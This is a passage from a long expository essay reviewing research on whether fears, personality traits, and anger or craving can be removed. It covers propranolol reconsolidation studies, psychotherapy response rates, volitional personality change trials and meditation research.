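If the problem is that the old memory survives, one solution is to disrupt the memory itself. After someone recalls a memory, it seems to become unstable for a few hours, and the brain must make new proteins to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. Drugs that block this protein production can disrupt fear memories in animals. In people, the psychologist Merel Kindt and her colleagues in Amsterdam used propranolol, a common heart drug that dampens the effects of noradrenaline.

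In a typical three-day version of their experiments, volunteers first learn that a shock may follow either of two pictures but not a third. The next day they see one of the two frightening pictures again and take propranolol. On the third day, the researchers measure how strongly the volunteers startle at each picture. If the drug has disrupted the recalled memory, the volunteers should still fear only the picture they didn't see on the second day.

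*Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* reports that in a series of these early experiments, propranolol eliminated the startle response to the recalled picture. The effect extended to related pictures and other settings. It was still present a month later, and fresh shocks did not bring the fear back. The volunteers still knew which picture had come before the shock but no longer feared it, unlike people with spider phobia, who are afraid although they know they are fairly safe.

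That paper's own experiment, however, failed to reduce fear. Another experiment from Kindt's laboratory, reported in *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, also failed, whether volunteers recalled the memory in the original setting or a new one. However, those volunteers had learned the fear only weakly. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022), Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, including Kindt, then tried to repeat one of the laboratory's earlier successes. They gave everyone propranolol and varied how surprising the reminder was, since a single surprise had previously seemed to make the memory unstable. This time it had no such effect, though they warn that the result is hard to interpret.

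*Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* shows how easily a treatment can seem to work when it hasn't. Volunteers who took propranolol recalled one of two pictures that had been paired with shocks. They feared it no more than a harmless picture and less than the other shock picture, as would be expected if the drug had erased the fear. But comparison with a placebo group showed that the drug hadn't lowered fear of the recalled picture. Fear of that picture seemed reduced because fear of the other shock picture was unusually high.

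Supporters of the method have a reasonable explanation for the failures. The review *Fear not* attributes them to reminders that did not make the memory unstable, which left propranolol with nothing to disrupt. This may be right, but researchers mostly infer that a memory became unstable from the drug's success, so the explanation could excuse almost any failure. It would be far more convincing if they could tell before the final test which memories had become unstable.

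*Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* reports a newer success. Volunteers who had learned to fear a signal for a shock took propranolol before feeling the shock again, instead of seeing the signal. Their fear fell and was less likely to return. The experiment compared them with groups who took a placebo, took the drug with no reminder or took it eight hours later, but each group had only about 15 people.

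*Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial* tested propranolol in people with spider phobia. They faced a tarantula, took propranolol or a placebo, and reported their fear of spiders over the next year. The data for the whole year were only about twice as likely if propranolol worked better than the placebo as if it made no difference, which is very weak evidence. The evidence that the drug worked better was much stronger from four weeks onwards. But among people who took the drug, those who did not meet a spider again until later reported more fear than those who met one within days, and did about as well as the placebo group.

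Propranolol seems to have made an early encounter with a spider more useful, with practice still contributing to the change, rather than simply erasing the fear. If it had erased the fear, the timing of the next encounter should not have mattered much. So far, memory disruption is an interesting but unreliable way to change a fear, and not yet a proven way to remove one.

### How many people therapy helps

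Many patients still have substantial symptoms after therapy for phobias or OCD, as is common with other mental disorders. The 2024 analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues covers 441 randomised trials with 33,881 patients and applies the same standard to all of them, a symptom score at least 50% lower at the end of treatment than at the start.

| Disorder | Responded to therapy | Responded in control group | Average number of sessions |
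|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 19% | 11 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 38% | 10% | 10 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 38% | 5% | 12 |
| Panic disorder | 38% | 16% | 10 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 36% | 15% | 11 |
| Social anxiety disorder | 32% | 12% | 11 |
| Specific phobia | 32% | 9% | 3 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 24% | 15% | 54 |

Therapy worked better than the control condition for every disorder except borderline personality disorder, where the difference could be due to chance. That disorder involves lasting instability in emotions and relationships, so it is closer to a personality trait than a phobia is. Patients with it had about 54 sessions on average, but their control groups often received another kind of intensive care, which makes therapy look less useful than it would against a waiting list.

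People in the control groups received no special procedure, but they had volunteered for treatment, so most of them presumably rejected what was wrong with them and wanted to change it. In the OCD trials, where most control groups were waiting lists, only one in twenty of these people improved by half. This is probably the closest thing in the record to a measure of what rejecting a disposition achieves by itself, although the trials cover only a few months, and people on a waiting list may put off trying to change until their treatment starts.

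The true benefit of therapy may be a little smaller than the table shows. Only about a fifth of the trials had a low risk of bias, and among the depression trials, the response rate in this low-risk group was 37% instead of 42%. In a newer review in World Psychiatry (2026), Cuijpers and two colleagues conclude that more than half of patients do not respond to psychotherapy. They found no sign that the results of depression care have improved since the 1990s, and they expect progress to come from many small improvements.

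According to the same review, fewer than 40% of people with depression, anxiety or substance use disorders receive any treatment, and less than half of those treated receive care that meets minimal standards. If 42% of people receiving adequate care responded, as in the depression trials, that care would produce a response in at most about 8% of everyone with the disorder. Others improve without it, but the limited reach of adequate care helps explain the observation in *Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders* (Cuijpers, 2026) that effective treatments have not made mental disorders less common.

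### Relapse after depression

The tendency to become depressed is a disposition, and it often outlasts an episode of depression. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Metacognitive Therapy for Depression* cites research in which as many as 85% of people who recovered from major depression had another episode within 15 years. After cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients examine their thoughts and practise acting differently, 29% to 39% relapse within a year and 40% to 60% within two years.

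If 42 of every 100 patients respond, and those who respond relapse at these rates, about 26 to 30 are still better after one year and 17 to 25 after two. This is only a rough illustration, because studies usually measure relapse among people who have recovered fully, not among everyone whose symptoms have halved.

The benefits of therapy may last longer than those of medication. *Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression* describes a trial in which 21% of patients relapsed within two years of cognitive therapy, compared with 50% of those who had taken antidepressants. Several other trials found no clear difference. If the advantage is real, it is most likely because patients keep using what they practised in therapy, whereas a drug stops working soon after they stop taking it.

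Further training after recovery also helps prevent depression from returning. *Psychological interventions to prevent relapse in anxiety and depression* pooled 21 comparisons and found that it reduced the risk of another episode by about a quarter, though roughly 35% of those who received it still relapsed over an average of 16 months. The same review describes a trial with people who had recovered from anxiety disorders and were coming off antidepressants, in which CBT made no difference to the relapse rate (67% against 65%). The drug had evidently been suppressing the anxiety in many of them.

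### What insight adds to practice

Insight, in the sense of recognising that a fear is unreasonable, seems to help treatment a little. Maijer and colleagues found that the women who considered their fear of spiders most irrational gained somewhat more from exposure. They may have been more willing to pick up the spider, or less inclined to explain away the fact that it didn't hurt them. How automatic the fear felt did not predict the result, so feeling unable to control a reaction is no reason to expect treatment to fail.

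Insight can also be a result of treatment. *Concentrated ERP for Patients With Difficult‐to‐Treat OCD* tracked how clearly patients saw that their obsessions were unreasonable. Their insight improved during treatment and declined over the next three months. Those whose insight improved most had milder symptoms at the end, but insight and initial severity together explained only about 9% of the differences between patients. The practice may have produced the insight, since it is easier to see that a door handle is harmless after touching it for four days.

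Therapists disagree about whether challenging a patient's thoughts works better than exposure alone. Ougrin (2011) set out to resolve this disagreement in *Efficacy of exposure versus cognitive therapy in anxiety disorders*. The response rates in the 2024 analysis don't clearly favour either side. For post-traumatic stress disorder, 52% of patients responded to cognitive therapy focused on the trauma and 36% to exposure. For OCD, 43% responded to exposure with response prevention and 38% to CBT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures come from different trials with different patients, so the comparison is only rough.

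These results count against the idea that beliefs are irrelevant and only repetition matters. But cognitive therapy involves much more than noticing that a belief is false. Patients write down what they expect, test it and go over the result, often many times, and exposure includes much of the same. Someone who reads that house spiders are harmless may end up with the same opinion as someone who predicts a bite, holds out a hand and isn't bitten, but the second person is much more likely to become less afraid.

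## Personality traits people want to change

Someone can lose a fear of spiders and still be an anxious person. Anxiousness in this broad sense is a personality trait, a tendency that shows up in many situations and usually changes slowly. Psychologists commonly describe personality with five broad traits, the "Big Five". These are extraversion (being outgoing and assertive), agreeableness (being kind and considerate), conscientiousness (being organised and hard-working), openness to experience (being curious and imaginative) and emotional stability (being calm and not easily upset). The opposite of emotional stability is neuroticism.

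Most people would like to change at least one of these traits. Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018), in *You Have to Follow Through*, cite questionnaires in which 85% to 95% of people wanted more of each trait. When researchers asked people whether they would like to change anything about their personality, about two thirds named something. The second figure is probably the better guide, since people can easily tick a box for more kindness or calm without much wanting to change.

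*Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?* (2021) surveyed 13,278 students in 55 countries and Hong Kong, and 60% said they were trying to change their personality. The share ranged from 21% in Kenya to 82% in Thailand. Among those who described their aim, 30% wanted more emotional stability, 20% more conscientiousness, 16% more extraversion and 14% more agreeableness.

People seem to choose these goals more for their happiness than for moral reasons. In *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, Gander and Wagner (2023) asked more than 9,000 adults about 24 good qualities, such as kindness, creativity and perseverance. On average, people wanted more of all 24, especially those they lacked. They more strongly wanted qualities associated with well-being, but a quality's moral value did not predict how much they wanted it.

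These figures overstate how many people reject a trait, because they include people like a fairly sociable student who would like to be a little more sociable but doesn't reject the way she is now.

### What a change of 0.3 means for one person

A typical questionnaire has 12 statements for each trait, such as "I am someone who is outgoing, sociable". People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their score for each trait is the average of those ratings. The 377 students in Hudson and colleagues' study averaged 3.30 for extraversion, with a standard deviation of 0.69.

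Researchers report change in standard deviations, and many of the effects below are around 0.3. For these students, that is about 0.2 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to raising two or three of the twelve answers by one step. If scores are normally distributed, an average student who changed this much would overtake about 12% of the others, and a shy student who started one standard deviation below average would move from the 16th percentile to the 24th.

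Removal is harder to define for a trait such as neuroticism than for a phobia, because everyone has some level of the trait. The nearest equivalent is reaching a level that the person no longer objects to and staying there without effort. Studies of traits usually report the average change rather than how many people manage this. An average change of 0.3 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed slightly, or that a fifth of the group changed by 1.5 standard deviations and nobody else changed.

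### Wanting, planning and doing

*Volitional personality trait change* (2015), by Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley, reports two 16-week experiments with students that tested whether people can change a trait because they want to. In both, students who wanted more of a trait tended to report a larger increase in it than students who didn't. The changes were very modest, according to Jarrett's summary, *You can change your personality at will* (2015).

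In each experiment, half of the students also got help. In the first, with 135 students, the helped group listed three ways to reach their goal every week. Many of their ideas were vague, such as "be more sociable", and this group changed less than the students without help. In the second, with 151 students, the helped group wrote down specific steps, such as phoning a particular friend to suggest lunch, and made if-then plans that tied an action to a situation. This group changed more than the students without help.

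Specific plans may explain the difference, but no single experiment compared the two kinds of help. Jarrett also notes that students' wish to change faded as their scores moved in the direction they wanted. This may be because they had changed, but it could also be because they had merely come to see themselves more favourably.

In the 2018 study, all but one of the 377 students chose at least one trait to work on, and 60% included emotional stability. Every week for 15 weeks, they accepted one to four "challenges" from a list, and a week later they reported how often they had done each one. The challenges ranged from tidying the apps on a phone's home screen to organising a social event.

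Students who completed no extraversion challenges became slightly less extraverted, by 0.04 standard deviations a month. Those who completed two a week became more extraverted by 0.17 standard deviations over the whole 15 weeks, roughly equivalent to raising one or two questionnaire answers by one step. Conscientiousness and emotional stability followed a similar pattern. The result for agreeableness was unclear, and students who completed more openness challenges became slightly less open.

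Once Hudson and colleagues accounted for the challenges students completed, choosing a trait to work on made no clear difference to most traits. Accepting challenges without completing them seemed to backfire. Among students who had completed the same number of extraversion challenges, each additional nine accepted went with a relative fall in extraversion of about 0.1 standard deviations over the study. Perhaps repeated failure convinced these students that they were shyer than they had thought, or signing up felt like progress and left them less inclined to do anything else.

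The evidence that good intentions do harm is weaker than the evidence that they don't help. Students who accepted many extraversion challenges nearly always completed many (the correlation was 0.90), so the estimate of harm depends heavily on the few who didn't. When the researchers didn't account for how many challenges students completed, those who accepted more did no worse on any trait except openness.

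It is also unclear whether the challenges caused the improvement. The students chose how many to complete, and someone who was becoming more outgoing for another reason, such as a new group of friends, would find it easier to talk to strangers.

### How much coaching adds

*A systematic review of volitional personality change research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024) brought together the studies of people trying to change their own traits. Its supplement allows a rough comparison between wanting to change and getting help.

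| Group | Average change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Young adults in general, over three months | 0.04 |
| People with a strong wish to change but no help, over three months | 0.14 |
| People given help, from start to end of the programme | 0.22 |
| People given help, from start to a later follow-up | 0.37 |

The 0.14 includes change that occurred in the participants generally, so it is not all due to the wish to change. Only some studies had a follow-up, and in those the average change was already 0.31 at the end of the programme. Their participants therefore seem to have kept what they gained, but the rise from 0.22 to 0.37 doesn't mean that people kept improving after their programme ended.

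The estimate for people given help comes from only seven studies, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.43. The difference between 0.22 and 0.14 is also based on comparing different studies with different participants. The review therefore gives reasonable evidence that people who want to change do change a little, and much weaker evidence that coaching adds to this. The studies in the review lasted 4 to 178 weeks, averaging about 32, and the average participant was about 26 years old. Hardly anything is known about whether a change made at 25 lasts until 40.

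A change of surroundings seemed to help people break habits and stop using heroin, but it has no well-established effect on personality traits. Starting a job or becoming a parent could plausibly change someone's personality because it brings new demands and rewards. However, *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* describes the evidence as inconclusive.

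### What friends and family notice

Almost all of these results come from self-reports, and people may overrate their own progress. One way to check is to ask others who know them well.

*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with 1,523 people. Participants chose a trait to increase or decrease and used a smartphone app for three months. A chatbot in the app gave them daily information, feedback and encouragement. Friends, relatives and partners also rated their personalities.

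| Goal | Change in self-ratings | Change in ratings by others |
|---|---|---|
| More of a trait | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Less of a trait | −0.58 | −0.22 (could be chance) |

Both kinds of rating were still changed three months after the programme ended. The comparison with people who didn't have the app covers only one month, because the control group then started using it.

Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the trial in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* and reported that only 552 of the 1,523 participants answered the questionnaire at the end. If those 552 improved by about half a standard deviation and everyone else stayed the same, the average improvement among all who started would be about 0.2 standard deviations.

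The second row of the table matters most here because people who reject a trait usually want less of it, and others noticed no clear decrease. This may be because neuroticism is hard to see from outside. If someone lies awake worrying less often, her friends may not notice because they never knew she did. It is equally possible that people worry as much as before but have come to think of themselves as calmer.

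Olaru and colleagues looked separately at people who wanted less neuroticism, more conscientiousness or more extraversion. Friends and family generally reported small changes that could have been due to chance. These groups had only 110 to 168 people each, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. On the other hand, participants recruited their own raters, who may have known about the goal and rated them generously.

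The self-ratings changed unevenly. People who wanted to be more extraverted rated themselves as much more sociable, but did not report similar gains in other parts of extraversion, such as assertiveness. People who wanted to be more conscientious rated themselves as moderately more productive and organised, but no more responsible. People who were merely flattering themselves would probably have reported gains in every part of the trait. The pattern fits people who had practised particular things and got better at them, which is a narrower change than becoming an extravert.

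Hudson found that students who accepted a challenge but didn't complete it reported no benefit. If expecting to change were enough to alter people's answers, these students should have reported some. But completing a challenge may itself have persuaded students that they were changing. Harder challenges didn't consistently bring more benefit, which is a little odd if practice caused the changes, although students may have chosen challenges that suited their level.

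### Self-descriptions and quick associations

Another check is an implicit measure. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, followed 165 adults aged 19 to 78 through eight weekly two-hour group sessions. The first half dealt with stress and emotions, and the second half with social skills. Participants filled in questionnaires and took a version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), the sorting test used for racial bias. This version measured how readily they associated themselves with words such as "calm" or "talkative".

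The averages below combine the younger and older participants, who changed by similar amounts during the course. Higher scores mean more of the trait.

| Measure | Before | After eight weeks | Twelve months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability, questionnaire (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
| Extraversion, questionnaire (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Emotional stability, implicit | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
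| Extraversion, implicit | −0.21 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

On a questionnaire, people rated themselves as much more emotionally stable after the course, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, and still did so a year later. Their implicit scores for emotional stability did not clearly change. Extraversion rose on both measures during the course. A year later, more than half of the questionnaire gain had disappeared, but the implicit gain remained.

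These people may have learned to call themselves calm while their automatic associations stayed the same. Küchler and colleagues suggest that implicit change may need more time and repetition. But taking the test repeatedly could have distorted both implicit results. In the research on racial bias, untreated students' scores moved closer to zero when they retook the test. The same shift here would have raised the extraversion scores, which started below zero, and lowered the emotional stability scores, which started above it. This could have produced some of the apparent gain in extraversion and hidden a real gain in emotional stability.

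A control group would help settle this, but the trial's control group was a waiting list that covered only the period of the course, and this analysis doesn't use it. Only 100 of the 165 people took part in the twelve-month follow-up. Participants were also unusually willing, since they had paid a fee of up to 80 euros (partly refundable) and attended about seven of the eight sessions on average.

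### Changes during therapy

Far more people have had their traits measured during psychotherapy than in trials of this kind. In *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017), Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 207 studies, mostly of patients in treatment. Traits changed by about 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion. The type of therapy made little difference.

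The speed of the change surprised the researchers. Most of it came in the first month, and it levelled off after about three, according to Roberts. He told the Illinois News Bureau that in about three months, patients' ratings of their own emotional stability rose half as much as they normally would over an adult life.

Such rapid change may mean that the patients were recovering from an illness and their personality had not changed. A depressed man may rate himself as tense and unsociable, then return to his earlier answers once the depression lifts. Hudson and colleagues note that ruling this out would require measuring people before they became ill as well as during treatment.

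Roberts offers three reasons to think that traits really changed, and accepts that none is decisive. Treated groups changed more than control groups, people who weren't ill also changed, and the changes lasted well over a year without fading. The first and third would also be true if therapy cured an illness and the illness stayed away. The change in people who weren't ill is the most persuasive because recovery can't explain it, but only a handful of studies covered them.

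Patients treated for anxiety changed most, and those treated for substance use changed least. The anxiety result is partly due to measurement, because questionnaires on emotional stability include questions about tension and worry, which the treatment is meant to reduce. The substance use result fits Heyman's finding that former heavy drug users still tended to choose whatever was best at the moment. People can apparently stop taking a drug without changing much in their broader character.

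W. W. Norton's *Personality Change*, a textbook chapter, describes another review with less favourable results, in which being in therapy was associated with increases in neuroticism and decreases in conscientiousness. People often seek therapy when their lives are getting worse, which could explain the result without therapy doing any harm. More generally, changes in patients don't necessarily come from their treatment.

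The best reason to take the self-descriptions seriously is that they can predict later outcomes. Roberts cites a 2009 study of people treated for depression in which changes in neuroticism helped explain who avoided a relapse. If patients had only learned to give more cheerful answers, those answers should have been of little use in predicting relapse.

Part of the reported change is probably only a change in how people describe themselves, but this doesn't seem to explain all of it. In the smartphone trial, friends saw about two thirds as much change as participants did when the goal was to gain a trait, and less than half as much when the goal was to lose one. Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026) write in *Volitional Personality Development* that the field's main needs still include ratings by others, measures of behaviour, long follow-ups and comparisons with other active programmes.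 They also warn that programmes for changing personality may pressure people to conform. If so, some participants may be trying to lose a trait that mainly bothers other people.

Even accurate ratings would not show whether the old tendency had gone. A shy woman who makes herself speak to two strangers a week may truthfully describe herself as outgoing, and her friends may agree. The standard questionnaire doesn't measure how much effort this takes her or how she would behave if she stopped trying.

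## Meditation and the aim of uprooting anger and craving

Personality programmes aim to make an irritable person somewhat less irritable. Early Buddhist texts make a much bolder claim, that training can end anger and craving permanently. They are also unusually specific about what must be removed and in what order.

### Ten fetters and four stages

*Fetters*, a discourse of a few lines in the Pali Canon (the oldest surviving Buddhist scriptures), lists ten "fetters". Buddhist tradition holds that these tie people to suffering and rebirth, and that practitioners lose them in four stages. *The Sutta List of Ten Fetters* summarises most of these stages.

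| Stage | What happens to the fetters |
|---|---|
| Stream-enterer | Belief in a self, doubt, and attachment to rites and rituals end |
| Once-returner | Sensual desire and ill will weaken |
| Non-returner | Sensual desire and ill will end |
| Arahant | Passion for form, passion for the formless, conceit, restlessness and ignorance end |

A stream-enterer no longer believes in a permanent self but can still lose their temper, and conceit lasts until the final stage of awakening. This resembles Gendler's view that a response can continue after the belief behind it is gone.

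The texts also distinguish a tendency from the feelings it produces. In the Mahāmālunkya Sutta, another discourse, the Buddha says that a newborn baby has no notion of sensual pleasure but already has the underlying tendency to desire it. Deep concentration quiets anger and desire while it lasts, but both can return afterwards. An uprooted fetter is like a palm tree cut down to a stump, which never grows back. This difference is very close to the one between suppressing a disposition and removing it.

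### What the practitioner does

The canon prescribes developing "four establishments of mindfulness" (the translation in dhamma.gift's *The Book of the Nines*) to abandon the first five fetters. These are sustained attention to the body, feelings (pleasant, unpleasant or neutral), the state of the mind, and the patterns by which mental states come and go.

Suppose a woman is meditating on her breath and remembers an insult from that morning. She notices that her jaw is tight, that the sensation is unpleasant and that her mind is angry. She watches what sets the anger off and what makes it subside, without arguing with it or acting on it. After seeing this many times, she is supposed to stop treating the anger as hers or as something to act on, and eventually it is supposed to stop arising. Practitioners usually also train their concentration and follow moral rules. Monks and nuns give up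 sex, most possessions and family life as well, which removes many of the usual cues for desire and anger.

Modern mindfulness courses teach only part of this. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) cites scholars who say that most forms of Buddhism value studying scripture above meditation as a way to change deeply. Other scholars it cites think the practice in the scriptures is closer to reflecting on impermanence than to paying attention without judgement. A disappointing result from an eight-week course is therefore only weak evidence against the traditional claim.

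### What would show that anger had gone

A convincing study would start with people who anger easily, measure their anger before they begin meditating, and follow them for years. Researchers would provoke them without warning, when they were tired and away from the monastery, and preferably some months after they had stopped meditating. The researchers would record bodily reactions as well as behaviour, and ask the people who live with the practitioners what they are like at home.

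Even this could only put an upper bound on how much anger was left. If someone stays calm through n separate provocations, the highest reasonably plausible chance that a provocation angers them is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. After 30 calm responses, p is still about 10%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 300. These figures assume that the provocations are independent and equally annoying.

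Self-report is a poor measure of meditators' progress. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* (Ehmann, Sezer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which American college students scored about the same on mindfulness questionnaires as monks from Theravada, the branch of Buddhism that preserves the Pali Canon. The two groups probably understood the questions differently, although it is also possible that years in a monastery had not made the monks more mindful. Monks also have reasons to keep quiet about their progress, because the monastic code forbids them to tell lay people about genuine attainments and requires expulsion for knowingly claiming false ones.

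A teacher's certification is weaker evidence than it seems that a student has uprooted anger and craving. Teachers usually rely on interviews and on how the student behaves in a setting where almost everyone is polite. They also have an interest in producing accomplished students, and students know which answers suggest progress.

Brain scans avoid some of these problems, but the samples are tiny. *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* is a study of one 52-year-old meditation teacher with at least 20,000 hours of practice. *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* has three participants, all men, with an estimated 9,000 to 35,000 hours or more. Such studies can show that an unusual mental state is possible, but not how many people who start meditating reach it, or whether these men were already unusually calm when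 they started.

### Mindfulness courses against other treatments

Mindfulness courses help people, though often no more than the alternatives would. A meta-analysis led by Julieta Galante found that mindfulness programmes outside clinics promoted mental health compared with doing nothing, but that other preventive programmes might work equally well. In *The Empirical Status of Mindfulness-Based Interventions*, Goldberg, Riordan and Sun (2022) reviewed 44 meta-analyses and found the courses similar or superior to established treatments. *Advancing the Study of Mindfulness-Based Interventions in Relation to Psychological Health* adds that many benefits seen in weaker studies disappear when the comparison group also does something active, such as another course. An active comparison matters because a friendly teacher, a supportive group and the expectation of feeling better may help even people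 who never meditate.

Mindfulness-based relapse prevention applies these methods to addictive craving. Standard relapse prevention teaches people to recognise and avoid risky situations and to cope with the ones they can't avoid. The mindfulness version adds meditation and teaches them to notice a craving and let it pass without acting on it. In *Relative Efficacy of Mindfulness-Based Relapse Prevention* (2014), Bowen, Witkiewitz and colleagues randomly assigned 286 people who had just completed addiction treatment to one of these two eight-week programmes or to ordinary aftercare based on the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous.

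| In the 90 days before the follow-up | Ordinary aftercare | Standard relapse prevention | Mindfulness-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any drug use, six months | 21.0% | 8.0% | 9.7% |
| Any drug use, twelve months | 13.7% | 17.0% | 8.7% |
| Any heavy drinking, six months | 15.8% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| Any heavy drinking, twelve months | 20.0% | 19.3% | 7.8% |

All of these percentages are somewhat too low because they are shares of everyone assigned to each group, so people who missed the follow-up (about a fifth at twelve months) count as having stayed off drugs and alcohol.

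The mindfulness group's most impressive result was for heavy drinking at twelve months, where it did clearly better than the group given standard relapse prevention. The result for drugs is weaker, since the two groups did not clearly differ in how many people used drugs at all. Among those who did, the mindfulness group used them on 31% fewer days, but that comparison includes only 24 people. Standard relapse prevention was better at delaying the first drug use.

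Bowen and colleagues suggest that the mindfulness group did better later because continued practice strengthened their ability to tolerate craving. This may be right, but only about two thirds of that group still used their skills weekly after a year, while everyone in the standard group who answered the question did. The outcomes were also mainly self-reported, and three of the researchers led mindfulness groups in the trial and earned money training others in the method.

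Later reviews have not confirmed the advantage. According to *Behavioral Treatments for Alcohol Use Disorder and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, a meta-analysis of nine trials found no difference in relapse between the mindfulness programme and comparable treatments. The research institute RAND pooled four trials and estimated that the programme roughly halved the odds of relapse, but the data were compatible with anything from an 83% reduction to a 44% increase.

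A newer trial measured craving, which none of these figures do. In *Mindfulness Training vs Recovery Support for Opioid Use, Craving, and Anxiety*, Schuman-Olivier, Goodman and colleagues (2025) studied 196 people taking buprenorphine, a drug that treats opioid addiction by partly replacing the opioid. Half joined a 24-week mindfulness programme, and the other half a support group using established techniques such as cognitive behavioural therapy. During the second half of the programme, the two groups used illicit opioids in almost the same share of two-week periods (13.4% and 12.7%). Craving, which participants rated from 0 to 10, fell by 67% in the mindfulness group and by 44% in the support group.

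This is better evidence about the disposition itself than anything in the 2014 trial. But everyone was still taking a drug that reduces craving, only 59% of the participants completed the final week, and there are no results from after the programme ended. The greater fall in craving also made no visible difference to opioid use, perhaps because use was already low.

### Kindness improves more clearly than anger

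The fetter of ill will is harder to study than craving, because few trials have measured it directly. The nearest evidence is a meta-analysis by Kreplin and colleagues, who found 22 randomised trials of meditation in healthy adults, with 1,685 participants, and could combine 16 of them. The programmes ranged from three minutes of meditation to a three-month retreat. Overall, meditation improved attitudes and behaviour towards others by roughly half a standard deviation (a correlation of 0.26), but the benefit depended heavily on what the trials measured.

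| Outcome | Correlation with meditation | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| Compassion | 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.49 |
| Connectedness | 0.22 | −0.05 to 0.49 |
| Aggression (reduction) | 0.11 | −0.17 to 0.48 |
| Prejudice (reduction) | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 |

The trials found no clear effect on aggression, the outcome closest to ill will. The plausible effects range from a slight increase to a large reduction, so the trials don't rule out an effect. The compassion result is less impressive than it looks, because many of these trials had people practise warm feelings towards themselves and others and then asked them about much the same feelings in a questionnaire.

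Kreplin and colleagues also reported that compassion rose only when the meditation teacher was one of the study's authors, and only in comparison with people on a waiting list. The correlation was 0.42 when an author taught the course and 0.26 when someone else or a recording did, which suggests that the teacher mattered, although the gap could be due to chance. The correlation was nearly the same against active control groups (0.37) as against waiting lists (0.36), but results against active controls varied more, so that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

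The quality of the trials is a bigger worry. Kreplin and colleagues rated 61% of them weak and none strong. Nearly half reported "marginally significant" results, which fell short of the usual statistical threshold. In one paper, the researchers treated a result that favoured meditation as support at a p-value of 0.069, but on the next page they called a result that didn't favour it non-significant at the same p-value.

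Others read this literature more favourably. *Spreading positive change* describes a programme of up to nine months in which compassion practice increased altruistic behaviour, and argues that much shorter training can help too. Both readings could be correct, because a person can become more generous without becoming less angry.

### People with thousands of hours of practice

If uprooting anger and craving takes decades, we should look for it in people who have practised for decades. Ehmann and colleagues reviewed studies of long-term meditators, defined as people with at least 1,500 hours of experience, or about an hour a day for five years. The studies covered pain, emotion, decision-making and unusual states of consciousness. The review describes no direct test of whether ill will or sensual desire had gone.

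The pain results are the most consistent. In one study, researchers applied painful heat to 14 Tibetan Buddhist meditators with an average of 27,000 hours of practice, and to 14 people who had never meditated. Both groups rated the pain as almost equally intense, but the meditators found it less unpleasant. The tradition predicts this kind of change, in which the sensation stays and the aversion to it weakens. But the difference was clearest when the meditators were doing a particular kind of meditation, so it may be partly a skill they were using at the time.

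Two studies suggest that meditation quiets emotional reactions more than it uproots them. In the first, 12 experienced Zen meditators and 10 beginners rated emotional pictures as less intense while meditating, and the experienced group showed no extra benefit. In the second, 20 German Zen meditators gave milder ratings to emotional words than people who didn't meditate, but the meditators had just meditated, whereas the others had watched a film. The groups did not differ on a task that demanded fast responses, so the meditators' automatic associations may have been the same as anyone else's.

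The study that came closest to provoking people used a bargaining game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse lopsided offers, apparently out of anger. In a study of 26 Buddhist meditators and 40 people who didn't meditate, the meditators accepted these offers more often. They may have been less angry, felt the anger but ignored it, or had different ideas about fairness.

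Nearly all of these studies compared meditators with other people at a single point in time. Hot-tempered people may be less likely to meditate for 10,000 hours, so the meditators may have been calmer from the start. Small samples also make the results less reliable. In one study of Zen meditators, those with more hours of practice were much less sensitive to pain (a correlation of −0.82), but a later study by the same team did not find this link, even though half of its participants had also been in the first study.

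Hours of practice are also a poor guide to progress along the path. Ehmann and colleagues distinguish long-term meditators from advanced ones, who can reach particular states or have reached particular stages. Most of the studies did not record whether participants had done either, so their data can't be used to test a claim about non-returners. The same researchers want future work to follow people over time and record these stages. *Toward a Unified Model of Advanced Meditation, Human Development, Meditation Maps* similarly argues for studying traditional accounts of how meditators develop, and includes "the cessation of suffering" among the capacities they may gain.

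### Higher self-regard and other unwanted effects

Meditation may strengthen people's tendency to overrate themselves, one of the dispositions it is meant to remove. Jochen Gebauer and colleagues (2018) followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four weeks, and measured how favourably they saw themselves. In both groups, participants thought more highly of themselves after practising than when they had not practised. Gebauer and colleagues suggest this happens because people come to regard any skill they practise as central to who they are, and then overrate themselves.

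This result is consistent with the fetters model, because conceit lasts until the final stage and few of these participants can have been near it. The result is a bigger problem for self-reports, because if practice makes people see themselves more favorably, meditators' reports of becoming less angry may partly reflect that change in self-image.

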